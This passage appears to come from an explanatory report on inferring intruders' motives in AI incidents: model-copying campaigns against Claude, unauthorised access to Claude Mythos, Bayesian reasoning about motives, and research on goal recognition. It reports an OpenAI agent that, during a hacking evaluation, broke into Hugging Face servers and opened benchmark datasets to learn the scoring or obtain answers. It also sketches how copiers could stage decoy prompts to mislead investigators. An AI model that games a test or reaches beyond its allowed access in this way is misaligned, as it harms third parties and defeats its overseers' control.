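0.60 × q + 0.05 × (1 − q) = 0.16

and q is 20%. The method needs a good estimate of both rates, and it gives no clue about which requests in the other 80% belong together.

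### Signs of copying

Prompt content can reveal a purpose that volume alone does not, as in the campaigns that Anthropic attributed to Chinese companies. DeepSeek's prompts gave Claude a finished answer and asked it to imagine, step by step, the reasoning that could have led there. Most people who already have an answer don't need thousands of invented explanations for it, but they are useful to a developer training a reasoning model, which learns from examples that include the steps.

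Two other kinds of request fitted the same purpose. In one, Claude graded answers against a fixed list of criteria. Anthropic took this as using Claude as a reward model, which scores another model's attempts during training so that the other model can improve. In the other, Claude reworded politically sensitive questions into versions acceptable to Chinese censors. Anthropic thought DeepSeek probably wanted these to train its own models to avoid censored subjects. This inference is the weakest, since a company could also use such rewordings directly in an app. But together the three kinds of request supply examples, scores and restrictions, which a developer needs and few other customers would want in combination.

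MiniMax's switch to a new Claude model within 24 hours of its release is harder to interpret. A copier would want to copy the best available model, but a reseller's customers also ask for the newest one. Suppose 70% of copiers make such a switch, 40% of resellers, 20% of personal users and 5% of saboteurs. The switch then raises the probability of copying from the 62% in the worked example to only about 76%. It supports the other evidence, mainly the concentration on agentic programming and tool use, but would be a poor basis for an accusation by itself.

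### What the Mythos users told Bloomberg

Hackread's *Discord-Linked Group Accessed Anthropic’s Claude Mythos AI in Vendor Breach* relays Bloomberg's report of 21 April 2026 about a group that reached Claude Mythos Preview through a supplier. A person familiar with the group told Bloomberg that its members wanted to try the models, not misuse them. They belonged to a channel on Discord, a chat platform, where members gather information about unreleased models. They guessed the model's web address from the pattern of Anthropic's other addresses, and someone who worked for a contractor helped them.

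That statement alone changes the odds very little, because people with worse intentions would say the same. The group's behaviour is better evidence. They gave Bloomberg screenshots and a live demonstration, which was likely to end their access. A group that meant to use the model for break-ins, or to sell access to it, would have had good reason to keep quiet. Their choice of an unreleased model and how quickly they went after it also match the row for curiosity.

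However, the group had used Mythos regularly since getting in, not just for a quick look, and Hackread calls the group's exact intent unclear. One member could also have had different plans from the rest. The prompts would be the best way to check what the group wanted, if the supplier or Anthropic kept them.

### What the opened datasets suggested

In the Hugging Face case, investigators had no statement from the intruder and at first did not know who it was. In its first disclosure, Hugging Face offered no motive but said its analysts had to separate real damage from decoy activity.

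The best clue to the intruder's aim was what it had opened. It controlled several groups of servers but read the contents of only five customer datasets. Their names and files suggested a link to ExploitGym and a similar test, CyberGym, according to the Hugging Face summary that Schneier quotes. The only customer records it read concerned search queries, and Hugging Face found no tampering with public models or datasets. A thief looking for data to sell would probably have taken much more, and a saboteur would have changed something.

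This suggested that the intruder wanted the answers to a benchmark (a standard test for AI models), but it did not identify the intruder, because any developer testing models on ExploitGym might want them. After OpenAI came forward, Hugging Face concluded that the agent had meant to steal the solutions to cheat on the test. Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026) studied the agents' own records in *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* and found instead that the agents mainly wanted to learn how the test was scored.

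The case also shows what happens when the true motive is missing from the list. Bayes' rule divides all the probability among the listed motives, so an investigator who had considered only the six in the table would have settled on one of them, perhaps with great confidence. Before July 2026, few people would have included "cheating on an exam". Investigators can partly correct for this by adding a category for unknown motives, with a prior of perhaps 5% and a moderate likelihood for every behaviour. If that category ends up the most probable, none of the listed motives explains the evidence well.

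### Research on recognising goals automatically

Computer scientists call this problem goal recognition. *Zero-Shot Goal Recognition with Large Language Models* (2026) defines it by a starting situation, the available actions, a finite list of possible goals, and a sequence of observed actions. The task is to find which goal the observed actions serve. One established method uses landmarks, the steps that any plan for a goal must include. For example, copying a model by querying it requires collecting many answers. Recognition becomes more accurate as the share of observed actions grows, because the agent passes more of the landmarks for its true goal.

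An intruder's early actions are often the least informative, since most intruders begin by testing a key, listing models and looking for more permissions. Hammouchi and Lenzini (2026), in *InferD*, built a decoy for AI services to address this difficulty. They argue that an automated agent's intent becomes clear over a long session of tool calls, since a single request reveals little. Most visitors don't stay that long, however. In the Danish study of Ollama decoys, Elzer and colleagues found that half the addresses sent no more than two or three requests.

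Hammouchi and Lenzini sort visitors into five classes: scanners, people cataloguing services, users of stolen or guessed keys, people exploiting software flaws, and agents. The classes are based on method, so a student and a reseller using the same stolen key would be in the same class. In an early deployment, the decoy received a program for collecting cloud credentials from three sources. The program's code made its immediate aim clear, but the thief could have had any motive in the table.

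Shinde and Doshi (2025), in *Modeling Behavioral Preferences of Cyber Adversaries Using Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, criticise earlier work for concentrating on the final goal and for assuming that it is on a known list. They try to infer an attacker's broader preferences from the records of a computer after a break-in:

1. They turn the records into a graph that shows which program started, read or wrote what.
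2. Starting from the point of entry, they mark everything the attacker's data or programs touched.
3. They compare parts of the graph with templates for typical attacker actions, such as gaining higher privileges or deleting evidence. In one attack this reduced a graph with 469,094 links to 17 actions.
4. They search for the preferences that best explain the sequence of actions.

The last step is called inverse reinforcement learning. Ordinary reinforcement learning finds good actions for a given reward, and the inverse version works back from the actions to the reward. Shinde and Doshi describe the reward as a weighted sum of six features, including impact, evasion and time spent in the system. They assume that an attacker in situation s chooses action a with probability

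P(a | s) = e^(β × Q(s, a)) / Σ e^(β × Q(s, a′))

Q is the total reward the attacker can expect after an action, a′ runs over all the available actions, and β measures how consistently the attacker picks the best one. Suppose an attacker can delete a file or leave it, and β is 1. If deleting is worth 2 and leaving it is worth 1, the probability that the attacker deletes it is e² / (e² + e¹), or 73%. An attacker who values both options equally would delete it half the time. One deletion is therefore weak evidence that the attacker wants to hide, but a series of deletions is much stronger evidence.

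The test used records of six simulated attacks from a programme run by DARPA, the US military's research agency. Each attack had 7 to 55 attacker actions. Two versions of the method ranked the six features similarly, with rank correlations of 0.77 to 0.94, where 1 means identical rankings. The lowest correlation was not statistically significant. These correlations measure how far the two versions agree, not how accurate they are, since both could make the same mistake.

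Shinde and Doshi also compared the results with features they had assigned to each attack based on how it was known to unfold. The Bayesian version's top group of preferences matched these features exactly in five of six attacks. But the comparison is partly circular, because the inferred preferences and the assigned features both depend on the same actions. For example, gaining higher privileges counts as a preference for impact. Downloading a tool counts as a preference for being discoverable, although the attacker presumably wanted the tool and accepted the risk of discovery.

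The features also fit the motives in this section badly. None of them represents an interest in money or data, and the method counts sending data out as evidence that the intruder prefers to stay in the system. None of the six attacks included data theft, so the test can't show whether the method would recognise a data thief. At present, the method may be more useful for comparing the styles of two intruders than for explaining what either wanted.

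*Towards Efficient Attack Tree Generation from Attack Graphs for Unobservable Target Analysis* (2026) notes that in ordinary intrusion detection, too, methods that learn from data can find abnormal traffic but do not directly model an attacker's strategic goals.

### Staged behaviour

Intruders who know how investigators reason can mislead them. A copier could add role-play prompts to look like a reseller, and a data thief could install a cryptocurrency miner so that the victim removes the miner and stops searching. If copiers disguised their prompts so well that only 10% of them looked narrow and repetitive, compared with 60% in the worked example, finding narrow, repetitive prompts would raise the probability of copying to only 21%.

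Much of the research does not address this problem. *Zero-Shot Goal Recognition* assumes that every observed action is accurate. According to *Repeated Deceptive Path Planning against Learnable Observer* (2026), classical methods assume that the observed agent takes a nearly ideal route to its goal, and usually judge a single episode. They do not learn from an opponent who deceives them repeatedly.

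Investigators can give more weight to behaviour that is expensive to fake or that the goal requires. An intruder can add a few hundred harmless prompts at little cost, but someone copying a model has to collect its answers, and a data thief has to read the data at some point. A reseller would have no reason to pay for 13 million exchanges just to look like a copier.

### Motives and AI agents

The word "motive" applies only loosely to an AI agent. Adrien Carreira of Hugging Face told Fortune that the agent "wasn't trying to break things", and OpenAI described its models as pursuing a solution to the test, without malicious intent. Both descriptions can be accurate if the agents' actions tended towards a particular result, even if the agents didn't want anything as a person does.

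When the intruder is an AI agent, investigators have to separate three purposes that usually coincide in a human thief. OpenAI wanted to measure its models' skill at hacking, it told them to exploit particular software flaws, and in practice the agents pursued a passing score. The instructions alone would not have revealed that the agents were pursuing a score, and an investigator who had seen only the break-in might have blamed OpenAI for ordering it.

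Agents can also leave better evidence of purpose than people do. Symantec's decoy captured an agent whose operators sent it their full instructions, and OpenAI's agents wrote down much of their reasoning. But some behavioural clues work less well. An agent can run day and night, so activity through the night doesn't suggest a group of customers. It can also continue through thousands of failed attempts, so persistence may show only that nobody had stopped the program.
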